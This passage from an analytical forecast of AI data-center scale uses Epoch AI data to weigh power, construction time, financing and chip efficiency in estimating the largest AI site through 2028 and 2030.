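Builders have so far found ways around the grid. SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. Two of the three Colossus buildings are off the grid and run on a 1.2 GW gas plant that the company built itself, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Meta's gas plants in Louisiana serve a similar purpose on a larger scale.

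However, there are signs of a slowdown. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle and Colossus 2 to keep the record for IT power close to its trend of doubling every ten months into early 2027, but the three record sites projected for 2028 reach only about half of what that trend predicts. In a fit that includes the projected sites, the record grows 2.3x a year up to now and 1.5x a year afterwards.

Epoch AI calls this weak evidence. The past trend comes from six records, and in two of them New Carlisle beat its own previous record. Allowing for errors in the dates and sizes gives growth rates from 1.5x to 2.9x. At the lower end of that range, the 2028 sites would be on trend. The data may also be missing some projects for late 2028. But a site drawing 4 GW in early 2028 would already be an enormous construction project, and Epoch AI says it has looked for the largest ones.

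This slowdown affects computing power less than it affects electricity, because chips that do more work per watt could keep the record for computing power near its trend. In June, Epoch AI expected Hyperion and Cedar Rapids to bring the record back to trend by early 2028. The trend line reaches about 5 million H100e in January 2028. Cedar Rapids is now at 2.25 million, so the forecast depends on Hyperion, whose 4.1 million is about a fifth below the line.

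### Build time

Construction sets a minimum delay. Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing to when total power passes 1 GW, and assumes 150 days between a roof being completed and operation starting. Its dashboard gives 2.1 years as typical. By the dates above, Colossus 2 took 15 months, New Carlisle 25 and Abilene 29. SpaceXAI had planned to reach 1 GW in 12 months.

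Colossus 2 had a head start because its first phase used an existing building. The other two started from bare land, so they are probably better guides to what larger sites will need. A builder that wants several gigawatts also has to order turbines, transformers and substations well in advance.

Local politics can stop a site before construction starts. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed OpenAI's site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. GlobeSt reports that planners in Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on an Amazon site because of unanswered questions. These disputes matter for forecasts of 2029 and 2030 but hardly affect those for 2027, because the largest sites that year will be ones that already have approval.

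### Memory and company cash

Lohn and Musser emphasised money as the limit, and that limit has come closer. *AI data centers* summarises a June 2026 report by Epoch AI that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend savings to keep building. Higher memory prices also mean that the same budget buys fewer chips.

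Borrowing can fund the growth for some time. The Next Web reports that Meta raised $27 billion for Hyperion through a deal that keeps the debt off its balance sheet. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. A project can also continue after a customer withdraws. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion there, with 1.5 million H100e due in November 2027.

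Growth in AI spending becomes harder to sustain closer to 2030. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it grew 1.7x a year, as worldwide spending on AI chips has done, it would reach roughly a tenth of GDP in early 2030. Companies would need far more revenue from AI by then to justify that spending.

The largest site could keep growing for a while after total spending slowed, because a company can concentrate its chips in one place. Pilz and colleagues estimated that a machine with 2 million chips would need between 1% and 27% of the AI chips made in 2030. One very determined buyer could obtain even 27%, though that would leave noticeably fewer chips for other customers.

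### Why two years is safer than five

Satellite images can already show most of what will determine the size of the largest AI site two years ahead. Sites normally take about two years to reach a gigawatt, so nearly every site that could be the largest in late 2028 must be under construction now or about to start. An analyst can count these sites, which rules out many sizes that a fitted trend allows. For example, the statistical range around Epoch AI's power trend goes up to 5.7 GW in January 2028, but the largest site expected at that date has about 1.6 GW.

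The remaining errors come from delays and changes of plan. In 2026 the delays were mostly two to four months, but they can exceed two years, as at Prometheus. For a quantity that grows 2.3x a year, a four-month delay leaves the actual level about 25% below the forecast. A wrong assumption about chips can cause a larger error, as in Cedar Rapids.

Almost no construction can be counted five years ahead, so the forecast depends on the growth rate alone. A power record that grows 2.3x a year would be 2.4 times as high after two years as one that grows 1.5x a year, and 8.5 times as high after five. Construction records help to choose between these rates for 2028 but not for 2031. Companies can also abandon early-stage projects at little cost, but they usually finish once they have bought the turbines and roofed the buildings.

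### Whether the trend can last to 2030

Forecasts differ on how much growth "the trend" requires. The table starts from Colossus 2's 1.48 million H100e and runs to June 2030. Its power figures assume the efficiency expected of Hyperion in early 2028, improving by 1.34x a year, the past rate for leading AI machines. Its cost figures assume $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Growth in the largest site | H100e in June 2030 | IT power | Capital cost |
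|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year (record since August 2024) | 100 million | 20 GW | $750 billion |
| 2.5x a year (leading machines, 2019–2025) | 38 million | 7 GW | $280 billion |
| 2.1x a year (enough for the forecast of Pilz and colleagues) | 20 million | 4 GW | $150 billion |

Pilz and colleagues expected 20 million H100 equivalents to need 9 GW. Chips are becoming more efficient than the extrapolation assumed, partly because Epoch AI measures 8-bit speed, in which newer chips gain more. The forecast of computing power could therefore come true with about half the electricity and for less than $200 billion.

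The case for continued growth is strongest for that bottom row. The largest site is already ahead of the 2025 forecast, so it can still reach 20 million H100e on time if growth slows from 3.3x to 2.1x a year. Meta has announced a campus of about the required size, with gas plants sized to power it. Companies have so far found ways around each obstacle, with a few months' delay.

The same reasoning counts against the top row. Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100e would need 20 GW at one site, about ten times the largest project that Epoch AI expects for 2028, and more than the largest technology companies can pay for out of current income. Growth in the record would have to speed up again just after the point where known construction shows it slowing. A trend fitted to less than two years of records, during an investment boom, is weak evidence that it will.

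The middle row is possible but less likely than not. It needs about three times the IT power planned for Fairwater in Wisconsin, two years after that site is complete, and the 2028 projects suggest that single sites are growing more slowly than this. Companies can also spread a training run over several campuses, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have. However, Epoch AI says that joining campuses into one cluster is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below the largest scale. If it becomes routine, training compute could keep growing after the record for a single site levels off, and forecasters would have to count the compute each company owns rather than the compute at the largest site.

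The first useful evidence about 2030 will come from satellite images of newly cleared land. If a site is going to draw 4 GW in June 2030, its land should be cleared by early 2028, and probably sooner, because sites have usually taken about two years to reach even 1 GW.
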